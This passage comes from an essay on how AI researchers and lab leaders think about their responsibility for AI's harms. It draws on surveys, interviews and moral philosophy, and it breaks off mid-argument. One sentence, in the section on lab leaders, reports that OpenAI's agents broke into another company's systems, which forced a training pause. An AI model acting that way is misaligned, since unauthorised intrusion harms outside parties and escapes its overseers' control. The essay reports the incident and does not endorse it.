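| Loss of jobs | 7.1% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Alignment and control (whether AI does what people want) | 4.0% |
| A few dominant actors controlling AI | 3.9% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Irresponsible developers or users | 3.0% |
| Nothing | 1.4% |

The UCL team drew most attention to the 3% who named existential risk, the danger that AI causes human extinction or some comparable catastrophe. This figure may leave out others who share that worry, because the question asked for only one. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5% but expects mass unemployment within a few years might well have written "jobs". The figure also depends on how the coders classified answers. They had separate labels for alignment and control, advanced AI, human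 disempowerment and unspecified fears about safety. Under the last label, one researcher wrote that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most tasks, is coming and "we are not ready". Adding all these labels to existential risk gives at most 12%, since some answers had more than one label. That is still a small minority, but it gives a different impression from 3%.

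Far more people worried about what happens after a model leaves the lab. Nearly a quarter named malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. O'Donovan and colleagues see in this the familiar view that the technology and its makers are neutral and the users are the problem. They suggest that some researchers believe in a "division of moral labour", with scientists responsible for research and society responsible for how people use it. Karanam adds that few of those who mentioned misuse described a particular case.

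These answers are weak evidence that researchers are shifting responsibility to others. The engineer whose improvement helped a criminal attack a hospital blames herself, but she would presumably write "malicious use" too. Many respondents also worried about the technology or the people who make it. The shares for hype, poor performance, concentrated power, opaque models, profit motives and training data add up to 21%, compared with 27% for the four kinds of use, though both totals count some answers twice.

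The questionnaire did include an item on responsibility, and two thirds agreed that the makers of an AI system should be "held responsible" for its effects in the world. This surprised O'Donovan and colleagues, who took it as a sign that researchers want to take responsibility. Perhaps they do, but the item wasn't about respondents' own responsibility. A university linguist who agrees with it may be thinking of OpenAI, and an engineer at OpenAI may be thinking of the executives. It's also unclear whether "held responsible" means blame, legal liability or a duty to put things right.

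Members of the public distinguish an AI company from its staff when a poll offers both as answers. YouGov asked Britons who would be most to blame if an AI system went rogue, and 56% chose the AI company while 14% chose the individual researchers or engineers. The Alan Turing Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2023) asked who should ensure that AI is used safely, and the most popular answer was an independent regulator, with 41%. The UCL team borrowed some of its questions from that survey, and its fuller report, the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), lists responsibility for safe use as a point on which researchers and the public disagree.

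### What frontier lab researchers told Jasmine Sun

Jasmine Sun, a writer in San Francisco who covers the culture of the AI industry, spoke to researchers at the frontier labs, a group the UCL survey mostly missed. For a personal project, she held hour-long, off-the-record conversations with them, some friends and some strangers, about their broad views on AI. She described the conversations in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation.

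Sun asked the researchers what they would tell an ordinary 17-year-old who gets Bs at school and doesn't think much about AI. Almost all of them, whatever their politics, said they had no idea, and most thought there would not be many jobs left. She said the vast majority of people she knows in the industry expect mass job losses within a few years, even if they disagree about what comes afterwards. She added that it is not unusual for lab researchers to put the chance of AI killing everybody at around 10%.

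Sun told them she found this hard to reconcile with their work, and asked why they were doing it. The most common answer was probably that the result will be worth it, because if AI goes well, it will cure diseases, make goods very cheap and let people live comfortably without working. A researcher who believes this can admit to helping cause the job losses without feeling guilty.

Many also believed that someone would build AGI whatever they did. If Anthropic left the race, OpenAI, Google and xAI would stay in it. (A later section covers this argument.) Some added that they could at least make the technology safer by taking part. These beliefs are in tension, since the second relies on the influence that the first plays down. They are consistent only if AGI is inevitable but how well it goes is still undecided.

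Sun has talked to many young workers who chose a job at an AI lab because they feared ending up in a "permanent underclass" of people with no capital and no way to earn a living once machines do the work. They thought shares in a lab would protect them. She thinks the phrase is partly an edgy joke and that most people don't take it literally, but she has seen people change careers because of it.

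A smaller group did not much care whether humans stay in control. At a conference, one man told Sun he worried less about what would happen to people than about "the monkeys", meaning humans, still running things. Another, whom she called very influential, was more interested in what AIs will do with each other in a thousand years than in what happens to humans next year. Someone who really thinks this has little reason to feel guilty about humans losing control, because he does not regard it as a harm. The interviewer wondered whether such remarks were just posturing, and Sun agreed that they involved some hyperbole.

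Sun, a journalist, did not say how many people she interviewed or how many gave each answer, so it is unclear how many people "almost everyone" refers to. Some of them were her friends. Speaking off the record may have made them franker, but it also means that nobody else can check what they said. Sun also has her own view, which is that she probably wouldn't build the technology if she believed what many of them believe.

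The interviewer began by asking whether the researchers felt guilty or worried, but Sun answered by describing what they believed and how they justified the work. The answer is useful evidence of the reasons people at frontier labs give, but it hardly shows whether those reasons ease any guilt or worry.

### Interview studies from 2019 to 2023

The earlier interview studies mostly describe a time before ChatGPT, when a typical AI developer was making a narrow tool for a particular customer. Vakkuri, Kemell and Abrahamsson (2019) interviewed eight people on three healthcare projects for *Implementing Ethics in AI*, and found that the interviewees counted only physical harm as relevant. One of them, a data analyst in Finland working on a statistical tool to detect social marginalisation, said it might misdirect a region's funds or lead a school to do something useless, "but no one is going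 to die because of it". The developers of a tool to help diagnose memory illness thought it was enough to leave responsibility with the user, since the tool did not make the formal diagnosis.

The same developers felt accountable for errors in their code and for keeping personal data secure, and they had established ways of handling both. They could also think of less direct ways their systems might harm people, but had no method for dealing with those. This looks more like a narrow view of their role than indifference. On that view, a good developer writes software that works, and someone else thinks about its wider effects.

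A companion study, *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues, 2019), covered six people at five companies, one of which made vehicles. All six said that it was useful to take ethics into account but that their own development practices did not. Most had taken some steps to prevent harm, but they still left the main responsibility to users, such as doctors who should make informed decisions about the system's output. They relied on users to catch the system's mistakes but saw little need to explain how it worked, because they thought users would gain little from technical details. Only one respondent, who worked on healthcare AI, took a more personal view of responsibility and felt directly responsible for some users' wellbeing. That fits the idea that physical danger makes responsibility feel personal, though it is only one person.

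Orr and Davis (2020), in *Attributions of ethical responsibility by Artificial Intelligence practitioners*, interviewed 21 people in Australia, seven each from universities, government and companies, whose projects ranged from government chatbots to autonomous weapons. These practitioners assigned responsibility to the powerful organisations that set the terms of a project, to users, and to AI systems that keep changing after their makers have finished with them. They also accepted a limited share, seeing themselves as intermediaries who had technical expertise but not much say over what to build.

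*The ethical agency of AI developers* (2023), based on interviews with 40 developers, concluded that developers had some authority to intervene in their systems on ethical grounds and often did not realise how many ethical decisions they were making. A programmer who decides which kinds of error a system should avoid, even if it then makes more errors of other kinds, may think of this as a purely technical choice. If so, developers who are asked how much responsibility they have will understate it, because they leave out decisions they never noticed.

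Others noticed ethical problems in their work but could do little about them. In *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) asked software engineers whether they had ever had ethical concerns about a system they had to work on. They received 115 responses in the summer of 2022 and interviewed 21 of the respondents. The most common concerns were military uses (17 people), privacy (14), advertising (13) and surveillance (11). Only three people mentioned putting others out of work, though by 2026 nearly all of Sun's contacts in the industry expected that to happen.

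Whether a concern was addressed depended largely on how much of the business it threatened. One company welcomed an engineer's report of a fault in software for construction cranes and investigated it. Another engineer objected to his employer's whole business, payday lending, but saw no point in saying so because "you're actually asking to shut down the business". Money worries and insecure immigration status also kept people quiet. An engineer who is sure a product is wrong but cannot stop it meets Jameton's definition of moral distress, so some of these people probably felt it.

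Widder and colleagues recruited volunteers who had concerns to report, so their study cannot show how common such concerns are. It also covered software of every kind. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) gives a broader view from the same period. It reports a 2019 survey of 524 machine learning researchers, in which strong majorities said that the field should give safety research higher priority and that its institutions should review work for possible harms before publication. However, it is easier to accept a duty for one's profession than for oneself, and a review board would make some of the decisions for the individual researcher.

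### What has changed since

People now mention a wider range of harms. The Finnish developers of 2019 dismissed anything that would not physically hurt someone, whereas the UCL respondents of 2024 wrote about elections, jobs, privacy, inequality and loss of skills. Part of this difference must come from the samples, since the developers were making products to order and the UCL respondents were mainly academics who had volunteered to discuss AI. Researchers have probably also learned about more harms from the public argument about AI since ChatGPT.

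Some developers still leave responsibility with the user. For *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) interviewed 14 people between October 2025 and February 2026 about AI systems meant to combat human trafficking. One technology developer argued that the creator never knows how people will apply a technology, so the ethical questions belong to the "applicator". An investigator who searched the dark web for evidence said that, after several layers of checking, it was up to the courts to decide. Both had thought about the problem and concluded that it was someone else's responsibility.

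Other developers in the same field let their concerns shape the design of their products. The makers of a chatbot for people at risk of exploitation assumed that an abuser could be watching the user, so they left out user accounts, added a quick-exit button and made sessions reset after two hours of inactivity. A team working on a screening tool for workers decided not to collect photographs, although frontline staff wanted them, because the risk to the workers was too great. These developers also depended on others to use their systems well, but they kept thinking about how the systems would be used.

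Lack of power is still a common complaint. One researcher wanted to spend time with the people who would use a tool for detecting forced labour, but the fellowship funding the work provided no money, contacts or authority for this. The prototype remained unfinished and the researcher lost motivation. Do-Ngoc and Carmel relied on interviews and did not watch people work, and 14 interviews in one unusual field cannot show how often any of this happens. But the field is informative because the people in it disagreed about what they were responsible for, even though they all want to fight exploitation.

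The excuses at the frontier labs may have changed because the harms have changed. An engineer can more easily blame a criminal who uses a model to attack a hospital than an insurance company that uses it to replace clerks, because replacing clerks is one of the uses her employer sells it for. This might explain why the researchers Sun met talked about abundance and inevitability rather than irresponsible users, but it is a guess, and Sun's interviews are too informal to test it.

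### Differences between groups

Researchers in companies and universities gave fairly similar answers to the UCL survey. Those in companies were somewhat more likely to name hype (7% against 4%) or jobs (9% against 7%) as their main worry, and almost none named the environment, against 2% in universities. They were also more likely to say that the public worries too much about AI. But 43% of them thought companies should need explicit permission to train on people's text and images, close to the 47% of academics who did. According to Karanam, about the same share of each group named existential risk.

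The groups may be similar partly because they overlap. Orr and Davis found that their interviewees had often worked in more than one sector and collaborated across all three. Researchers' expectations of AI seem to have mattered more than where they worked. Among those who thought AGI inevitable, 2% named hype as their main worry, compared with 10% of those who did not.

None of these studies measured how safety staff and capability staff (the people who make models more powerful) differ in their sense of responsibility. Sun's impression is that most capability researchers at the labs care whether their models are aligned, and she points out that a badly behaved model is hard to sell. She also thinks safety research has high status among technical people, partly because AI pioneers such as Geoffrey Hinton have warned about the risks. If she is right, safety staff are not the only people at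 a lab with a conscience. But a capability researcher might feel responsible for how the model behaves without feeling responsible for the jobs it eliminates when it works as intended.

The evidence on seniority is just as limited. Widder and colleagues' respondents had been writing code for 17 years on average, yet even relatively powerful engineers among them often could not get their concerns resolved, so experience alone does not bring control. In Sun's account, prominent people expressed indifference to human control, and young people had the strongest fear of missing out on a stake in AI. Both observations rest on a few anecdotes, and prominent people may have felt freer to say something shocking.

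### Worrying without feeling answerable

Regret is closer to felt responsibility than worry is, because people regret things they have had a part in. IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) describes a 2024 survey of 421 software developers, which the polling firm RIWI conducted for researchers at the University of Oslo and the Peace Research Institute Oslo. Over half said they had regretted the social impact of a project they had worked on for their current employer. The survey covered software developers in general, not AI developers specifically, and the question did not measure how strong their regret was. Someone may also regret what the company did with a project without thinking they should have refused to work on it.

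The UCL question about worries does not show whether respondents blame others or regret their own work. Suppose three people write "misuse". One blames criminals for what they do. Another blames the companies that release models too early, and has never worked for one. The third trained such a model and wishes she hadn't. All three count equally towards the 9.9%. The question also misses developers who feel strongly answerable for errors in their code, as the Finnish ones did, but who might have no particular worry about AI and write "nothing".

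To tell these people apart, a survey would have to ask whether they think their own work contributes to the outcome they fear, and whether they could do anything to prevent it. People convinced they could not prevent the outcome may stop feeling guilty, as Miceli and Castelfranchi point out, but they have no reason to be less afraid.

Belief in inevitability could have this effect. In the UCL survey, 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable. They were more likely than those who disagreed to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5% against 1%), and much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. Since so few named those worries, they may not be the same people who want rapid development. But someone could easily hold both views if they think the danger is real and that nothing they do will change it.

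## Influence over an outcome and control of it

Control is the ability to settle an outcome reliably and knowingly, while influence is only the ability to change how likely it is. People who say that nothing they do will change how AI turns out may mean that they don't control the outcome, which is true of almost everyone. They may also mean that they have no influence over it, which is a much stronger claim and often doubtful.

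### Measuring influence and control

To measure a person's influence over an outcome, take all the choices open to her, estimate the probability of the outcome given each one, and subtract the lowest from the highest:

Influence = highest P(outcome given a choice) − lowest P(outcome given a choice)

Suppose a safety tester can send the executives a blunt warning, a mild warning or no warning, and the chances that they release the model this month are 85%, 93% and 95% respectively. Her influence over the release is 0.95 − 0.85 = 0.10. These probabilities account for how other people will react, so a warning that everyone ignores gives her no influence.

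Control of an outcome requires an influence close to 1 and knowledge of what each choice does. If a visitor to an office must press one of two unlabelled switches, and one sets off the sprinklers, he has the greatest possible influence over whether the office floods. But he has no control of it, because he does not know which switch to avoid. Similarly, an executive who decides whether to release a model does not control the harm that follows if nobody understands what the model will do.

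The invented figures below sort some of one researcher's concerns.

| Matter | Lowest chance | Highest chance | Influence | What she has |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She reports her own test results honestly | 1% | 99% | 0.98 | Control |
| She checks her own code carefully | 4% | 95% | 0.91 | Control |
| Her team spends the next quarter on security | 30% | 55% | 0.25 | Influence |
| The company delays the release by two weeks | 5% | 8% | 0.03 | Influence |
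| A rival releases a stronger model this year | 90% | 90% | About 0 | Neither |

She comes closest to full control over her honesty. She has slightly less control over her code because a deadline or a sick child can get in the way. The table would look different for her chief executive, who controls the release date and may have some influence over the rival.

The formula counts bad choices as well as good ones. The researcher could email the model's files to a criminal, so she has considerable influence over whether an attack happens, but she could not do nearly as much to prevent one. When she is deciding between two courses of action, the useful figure is the gap between those two, which is her difference-making. Deciding which choices are open to her also takes judgement. Some of the software engineers Widder and colleagues interviewed kept quiet because their immigration status was insecure,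 and people can reasonably disagree about whether speaking up was a real option for them.

### A one-in-a-million choice

Suppose the researcher's decision about a safeguard raises the chance of a catastrophe that kills all 8 billion people from 10% to 10.0001%. She has almost no control over whether the catastrophe happens, but her decision makes it more likely by one in a million, which adds 8,000 expected deaths (8 billion × 0.000001).

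An expected death toll is an average over possible outcomes. The philosopher Derek Parfit's unpublished draft *What We Together Do* (Parfit, 1988) gives the usual method, which is to multiply each possible effect by its chance and add the results. An act with a 50% chance of saving twenty people and a 20% chance of killing five has an expected value of 10 − 1 = 9 lives. The figure of 8,000 deaths for the researcher's decision is also an average. The decision will almost certainly kill nobody, but there is a tiny chance that it will determine whether everybody lives or dies.

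The difference between influence and control explains much of the burden. If a friend tells an AI developer that she has practically no control over whether AI kills everyone, the friend is right. But the developer may still be right to think that her decision matters as much as one that would certainly kill thousands of people. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit granted that it may be irrational to worry about a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person, but thought a nuclear engineer should worry about the same chance of killing a million. Feelings are a poor guide to such small risks. In a 1988 draft, Parfit wrote that the right amount of fear of a tiny risk "is something we can't feel", and noted that some people refuse to fly while others don't bother with seat belts.

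Some thinkers would ignore very small chances. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon proposed treating any probability below one in 10,000 as zero. This rule is sensible enough for one person worrying about one accident, but it fails when many people face the same choice. If 100,000 builders each add one in a million to the risk and each treats that amount as zero, together they ignore a 10% risk.

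The figure of one in a million is invented, and nobody knows how to replace it with a real one. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, has put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Dividing that 10% by the number of people who build AI would give only an average, and one person's effect may be far from it. Parfit imagines people pouring pints of water into a cart for thirsty men in a desert. Each pint helps equally until the cart is full, after which any more water overflows. *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism* (Côté and Steuwer, 2022) makes a related criticism of charity evaluators, who tend to assume that benefits grow smoothly with the size of a programme.

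Nobody can check afterwards whether an estimate of one person's influence was right either, because the occurrence or absence of a catastrophe wouldn't show that somebody had changed its probability by a millionth.

People who build a technology may not even know whether their work makes harm more or less likely. A better safeguard makes a model harder to misuse, but it may also make the company comfortable releasing the model sooner. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes the same problem for a whole company in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). A lab in the lead can do more to pull its rivals towards safer practices, but being ahead also speeds up the field.

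This kind of doubt quickly reduces the expected benefit. If the researcher sees a 51% chance that her work lowers the risk by one in a million and a 49% chance that it raises the risk by the same amount, the expected benefit is 0.51 × 8,000 − 0.49 × 8,000 = 160 lives. At 50% it is zero. Nobody knows enough to tell her that she has 8,000 lives on her conscience or to her credit.

A tester can make many decisions without knowing the size of her effect on the outcome. Hiding a failed test almost certainly makes things worse, however large or small the effect. In other cases, a cautious choice is good whatever the facts turn out to be. Parfit describes ten miners trapped in one of two shafts as floodwater rises, with no way to tell which shaft they are in. Closing one gate saves all ten if they are in shaft A and none if they are in shaft B, and closing another does the reverse. Closing a third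 gate saves nine in either case. The rescuers should close the third gate, although they know that one of the other two would save all ten. Similarly, a tester who cannot tell which of two flaws is the dangerous one might spend her week on a check that catches most cases of both.

### Three labs and one disaster

Suppose three labs each release a model that helps people make a dangerous virus, and a terrorist uses what he learns to cause a disaster. In one version, any one of the models would have been enough. In the other, each model explains one step that the other two refuse to explain, so he needs all three.

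Suppose three labs each release a model, and a man uses this technology to cause a disaster. If we measure each lab's contribution by the difference it made, given what the other two did, the contributions don't add up to the whole disaster. Count the disaster as 1. If any one model was enough, the disaster would have happened even if one of the labs had held back, so each lab contributed 0 and the total is 0. If he needed all three, any lab could have prevented the disaster by holding back, so each contributed 1 and the total is 3.

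The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised a way of dividing a total that avoids this. Each lab's share is the average of what it adds when it joins the labs ahead of it, taken over every possible order of the labs. Three labs can be ordered in six ways. If one model is enough, the first lab in each order adds the whole disaster and the others add nothing. If the terrorist needs all three, the last lab adds the whole disaster. Each lab comes first in two of the six orders and last in two, so its share is one third in both versions.

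| | One model is enough | He needs all three |
|---|---|---|
| Difference each lab makes, given the others | 0 | 1 |
| Total for the three labs | 0 | 3 |
| Shapley value of each lab | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Total for the three labs | 1 | 1 |

In *Shapley values*, Sempere (2019) recommends using the Shapley value to people who want to know how much good they do. In one of his examples, ten people copy GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, and make it freely available. The first copy does all the damage, which he sets at 10 million units. If each person is judged by the difference they made, none of the ten did any harm, because the other nine would still have released the model. The Shapley value assigns each of them 1 million units of the damage. In another example, Newton and Leibniz invent calculus independently. Neither was necessary for its invention, and each gets half the credit.

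This rule has advantages for dividing credit or harm, since the shares add up to the total and equal contributors get equal shares. But it is a bad guide to what a lab should do next. One lab can prevent the disaster by itself if the terrorist needs all three models, but not if one model is enough. A lab that considered only its one-third share would miss whether it can prevent the disaster alone, which is the most important fact about its position.

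The shares also depend on how one counts the contributors. If one of the three labs splits into two companies that each release the model, and one model is enough to cause the disaster, each of the four contributors gets a quarter, so the two new companies together account for half the disaster. Sempere found something similar with a charity that reminds Indian parents to have their children vaccinated. If the government counts as a single contributor, the charity gets credit for 250,000 vaccinations. If it counts as ten agencies, all of them necessary, the charity's credit falls to about 45,000, though it has done the same work. The formula also doesn't measure blame. A lab that tested its model thoroughly and a lab that hid the results would get the same one-third share.

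### Many hands

In 1980, writing about public officials, the political theorist Dennis Thompson named the problem of many hands, in which many people contribute to an outcome and it is hard to say which of them is responsible. The problem is harder than dividing blame into shares, because different people may each meet only some of the conditions for blame.

In the hospital attack described earlier, the engineer might have improved the model's coding without ever seeing the security tests. A tester might have seen that the model could break into computer systems but had no power to stop the release. An executive might have had that power but read a one-page summary that left the result out. None of the three would then have had both the knowledge and the power to stop the release, even though the group had both.

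One response is to hold the company responsible. It can pay damages and change its procedures, but it can't feel guilt, and the engineer may feel that somebody should. Another response is to ask who decided that executives would read only a summary. Ignorance is a weak excuse for an executive who prefers not to hear bad news. Whoever was responsible in the past, the company can easily require one named person to read the full results before the next release, so that the same person has both the knowledge and the power to act on it.

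### Parfit's mistakes in moral mathematics

Parfit devoted a chapter of *Reasons and Persons* to errors people make when adding up the effects of their actions. One is to think that each contributor to a joint effort achieves only a share of the result. *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* (2026), a blog post, illustrates this with two people who together save two lives, when neither could have saved anyone alone. If either had stayed at home, both victims would have died, so each should think of herself as saving two lives, even though claiming one seems more modest.

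Thinking in shares can lead people to do the wrong thing. In Parfit's example, it takes four people on a platform to raise a lift and save a hundred trapped miners. A woman is about to join three others there, but a fifth person would take her place if she left, and she could save ten other people by herself elsewhere. A quarter of a hundred is 25, which is more than ten, so by counting shares she would stay. By leaving she would bring the total saved to 110. (Her reasoning relies on the replacement turning up, a question that matters a good deal in AI.)

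Parfit's list of mistakes also includes ignoring small chances, as Buffon did, and ignoring small effects on large numbers of people. In Parfit's best-known case, many torturers each press a button that makes the pain of many victims imperceptibly worse, and together the presses cause agony. Similarly, an engineer who makes a chatbot slightly more flattering to a hundred million users may do serious harm overall without noticeably harming any one of them.

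Parfit argued in 1984 that it is a mistake to ignore what people do together. He imagined two men shooting him at the same moment, when either bullet alone would have killed him. Neither man makes a difference to whether he dies, just as a lab makes no difference by releasing a dangerous model if another lab's release is enough to cause the same harm. Parfit held that each man still acts wrongly, because they kill him together. Shrader-Frechette (1987), in *Parfit and Moral Mathematics*, objected that he assumed there was an easy and practical way to get from the total effects of a set of acts to responsibility for a single act. Eggleston (2009), in *Does Participation Matter?*, found Parfit inconsistent about whether merely taking part matters when it makes no difference.

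Parfit soon gave up this part of the theory. "I now believe that the mistake was mine," he wrote in 1988. He had decided that single acts are enough to explain what is wrong, provided we judge people by what they had reason to believe. If neither gunman knew about the other, each man attempted murder. If they agreed to shoot, each made it more likely that the other would. If they had no agreement but each expected the other to shoot, each should still have held his fire. Doing so could not have made things worse, and it might have saved a life if the other man held his fire too.

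Parfit pictures such situations as a landscape in which higher ground means a better outcome. People in a "flat valley" cannot improve the outcome by acting alone, but trying does no harm. On a "lower peak", anyone who moves alone makes the outcome worse, even though everyone could reach a higher peak together. Labs that consider slowing down disagree about which situation they are in.

Shelly Kagan's *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011) argues that individual acts matter even when they seem to make no difference. Suppose a butcher orders chickens in lots of 25. Most purchases have no effect on how many chickens die, but every twenty-fifth one triggers another order. A customer who doesn't know where her purchase falls in the count has a one-in-25 chance of causing 25 deaths, so the expected effect of buying a chicken is one dead chicken. Nefsky replied in the same year that the expected effect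 need not work out this way, and that in some cases no single act triggers anything.

In a hypothetical case, executives will delay a release if at least ten of the twenty people on a team object. One person's objection decides the outcome only if exactly nine of the other nineteen object. If each of the nineteen is as likely to object as not, and they decide independently, the chance of exactly nine objections is 18%. If each has only a 10% chance of objecting, the chance of exactly nine objections falls to about one in 31,000. One person therefore has much less influence when colleagues rarely object, even though the rule is the same.

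Nefsky later proposed that an act can help to bring about a result without making a difference to it. Roughly, an act helps if the result could still fail to happen partly because too few people act that way. On this view, the lone objector has a reason to speak while it is still open whether enough others will, but loses that reason once the decision is final. The idea is attractive, but she must judge when a result is still open, which may be nearly as hard as estimating the probability.

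### Whether responsibility requires control

Most people accept that nobody deserves blame for what they could not control. Thomas Nagel's essay *Moral Luck* (1979) showed that this principle, applied consistently, would leave little to blame anyone for. In one of his examples, a parent who has left a baby in a running bath realises, while rushing upstairs, that he has done something awful if the baby has drowned, but has merely been careless if it has not. He was equally careless in either case, so only luck separates the two judgements. Nagel extended the argument to the circumstances and characters people happen to have, and thought the problem might have no solution.

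Suppose a second engineer at a rival lab made the same improvement with the same care, but no criminal happened to choose her lab's model. If blame depends only on what people control, the two are equally to blame or equally innocent, and it makes no sense for only one of them to lie awake. Parfit drew this conclusion and argued that people should try to change reactions that depend on luck. He admitted that Nagel's reasoning also applies to heredity and environment, which are luck too, and he concluded that nobody deserves anything. Few people will accept that conclusion, but the narrower point still helps the engineer. She and her luckier counterpart should both judge their conduct by what they knew when they did the work.

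In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argue that responsibility requires only an undemanding kind of control, which they call guidance control. A person has it when she acts from her own way of deciding and that way of deciding responds to reasons, even if she could not have brought about a different result. In one of their examples, a learner steers a car to the right while an instructor sits at a second set of controls. If the learner had tried to go any other way, the instructor would have taken over and turned right. The learner had guidance control of the car even though it could only have gone right.

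The engineer had guidance control of her own work. Nobody forced her to improve the training data, and she would presumably have stopped if she had seen a good enough reason. She is therefore answerable for that work even if the company would have produced the same model another way.

To decide whether someone is responsible for the attack itself, Fischer and Ravizza also ask whether what happens in the world depends on what the person does. Their example is a man on a beach who sees a child drowning and decides not to help. Unknown to him, sharks would have stopped him from reaching the child. He is responsible for not trying, but not for failing to save the child. A tester who says nothing about a release that the executives would have approved anyway is in much the same position. She cannot know beforehand that they would approve it regardless, which is a good reason to speak up.

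Bernard Williams was more interested in what people feel than in what others may blame them for. His example is a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel a kind of regret that no bystander feels, because he was the one who hit the child. Williams called this agent-regret. Friends will rightly tell the driver that it was not his fault, but they would think it odd if he agreed at once and felt no worse than his passengers.

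Agent-regret may describe the engineer better than guilt. She can accept every argument that she is blameless and still be sorry in a way her neighbour isn't, and she may want to do something for the hospital. Guilt can fade once she is convinced that she couldn't have prevented the harm, but agent-regret need not, because it does not depend on believing that she could have.

However, she is more like someone who helped to design the lorry's engine than like the driver. The driver hit the child himself, whereas a criminal deliberately turned her work against a hospital. Few people expect an engine designer to feel personal regret over each road death. If builders had to feel agent-regret for every harm in which their work played some part, people who write widely used software would have to feel it almost constantly. Williams's example shows that regret can be fitting without fault or control,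 but it doesn't show how far along a chain of causes that regret should extend.

Iris Marion Young argued that people can be responsible for changing an outcome they neither control nor are to blame for. Her example in *Responsibility and Global Justice* (2006) was clothing made in sweatshops. Shoppers, retailers and factory owners mostly follow the accepted rules, yet together they keep seamstresses in terrible conditions. Young thought that everyone whose actions contribute to such a process shares a forward-looking responsibility to change it, which they can meet only by acting with others. How much each person should do depends on their power over the process, how much they benefit from it, their interest in changing it, and whether they belong to a group that can act together.

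By these tests the engineer has little power over releases, but she benefits from them through her salary and shares. She also belongs to a group that can act, and some AI lab employees have tried to do so by signing a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". One of them, Leo Gao of OpenAI, compared the coming acceleration of AI to "a runaway nuclear chain reaction" and called for coordination to slow down, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). With Young's account, she can ask what she and her colleagues could change, which is a better question than whether the attack was her fault.

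Young's account fits a race between companies, or the loss of jobs, better than it fits a single attack with an obvious culprit. Martha Nussbaum also pointed out a gap in it in her foreword to Young's last book, *Responsibility for Justice* (2011). Young did not want to blame people for their part in past injustice. But someone who has a duty to act and does nothing year after year has eventually failed in that duty, and it is hard to see why nobody may blame her for that. Young also did not indicate how much is enough, and a conscientious person may find a shared duty without a limit harder to live with than ordinary blame.

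### What lab leaders say they cannot do

The people with the most power over AI often say they have too little to control its development alone. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay about AI that speeds up its own development, describes a pause by one lab as "achievable immediately" but says it "accomplishes much less" than an agreed one. Anthropic argues that a lone pause would change who is in front without starting the wider deliberation the world needs. It expects that it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Axios reported that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, made a similar argument about the country as a whole, telling reporters that America can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause".

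Critics reply that these leaders do control their own companies. Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable. He believes Amodei is sincerely worried, but not enough to delay taking Anthropic public.

Events have supported the critics on this point. OpenAI paused its model training after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Axios reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach had forced the pause. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by six weeks and pushed back its releases. Neither company needed a law or a treaty to do this, but their control has limits. A chief executive can probably order a six-week delay, but one who ordered a two-year delay might well lose investors, then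 staff, and eventually the job.

When leaders say they can't slow down alone, they usually mean that they would lose a great deal or that it would do no good, rather than that they are literally unable to. These may be excellent reasons, but a person who continues for good reasons has chosen to continue, and has guidance control in Fischer and Ravizza's sense. Amodei seems to accept this. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he sorts his proposals by who can carry them out. Anthropic can let outside evaluators work inside the company, and has committed to doing so. Common limits on the pace of progress require the whole industry, and a global arrangement requires governments. In his November essay he calls halting AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

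The claim that stopping alone would do no good is about influence, and the evidence on that is mixed. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when Amodei announced the commitment on evaluators, Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. Amodei believes that a company can get its rivals to follow its example. He says that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices won them over, and that those companies then almost always become much more interested in the practice. Someone who can influence rivals that much through a hiring policy should expect a pause to have some effect on them too.

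The online post *what if anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities* proposes that Anthropic stop improving its models for three months, put everything into safety and let outsiders check. It argues that this would put enormous pressure on OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whose leaders have both talked of stopping if the others did. Several readers disagreed. One thought that Anthropic could make such a move only once, with very little chance of setting off a global pause, and another expected it to work better later, when researchers at more labs are worried. None of them could point to a precedent, and letting evaluators in is a much smaller sacrifice for a rival than halting its research.

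If the labs are in a flat valley of Parfit's landscape, a company that pauses alone loses money but does not make the world less safe, so it should try pausing. Anthropic thinks they may be on a lower peak, because a slowdown that lets the least cautious developers catch up "could leave everyone less safe". A participant in the discussion of the proposed pause doubted this. He or she argued that if a clever enough AI can solve the problem of controlling AI, whoever takes the lead will solve it that way, since nobody wants to lose control of their own system, and that if the problem is too hard for that, it makes no difference which company fails. This argument leaves out intermediate cases, in which only a careful lab would succeed. Anthropic's position depends on those cases being likely and on Anthropic being the careful lab, and outsiders have good reason to want more than the company's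 word that it is careful.

Leaders also control what their own lobbyists do, regardless of the race, even though they cannot decide whether legislators pass the rules they ask for. Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman, accused technology companies of saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. Axios reported that he cited OpenAI's effort to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits.

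## The argument that someone else would build it anyway

Many of the lab researchers Jasmine Sun interviewed said that someone would build AGI whatever they did. Hans Bethe had reasoned in much the same way about the hydrogen bomb. In full, the argument has five steps:

1. Other people will build the technology whether or not I help.
2. My refusal would therefore change very little.
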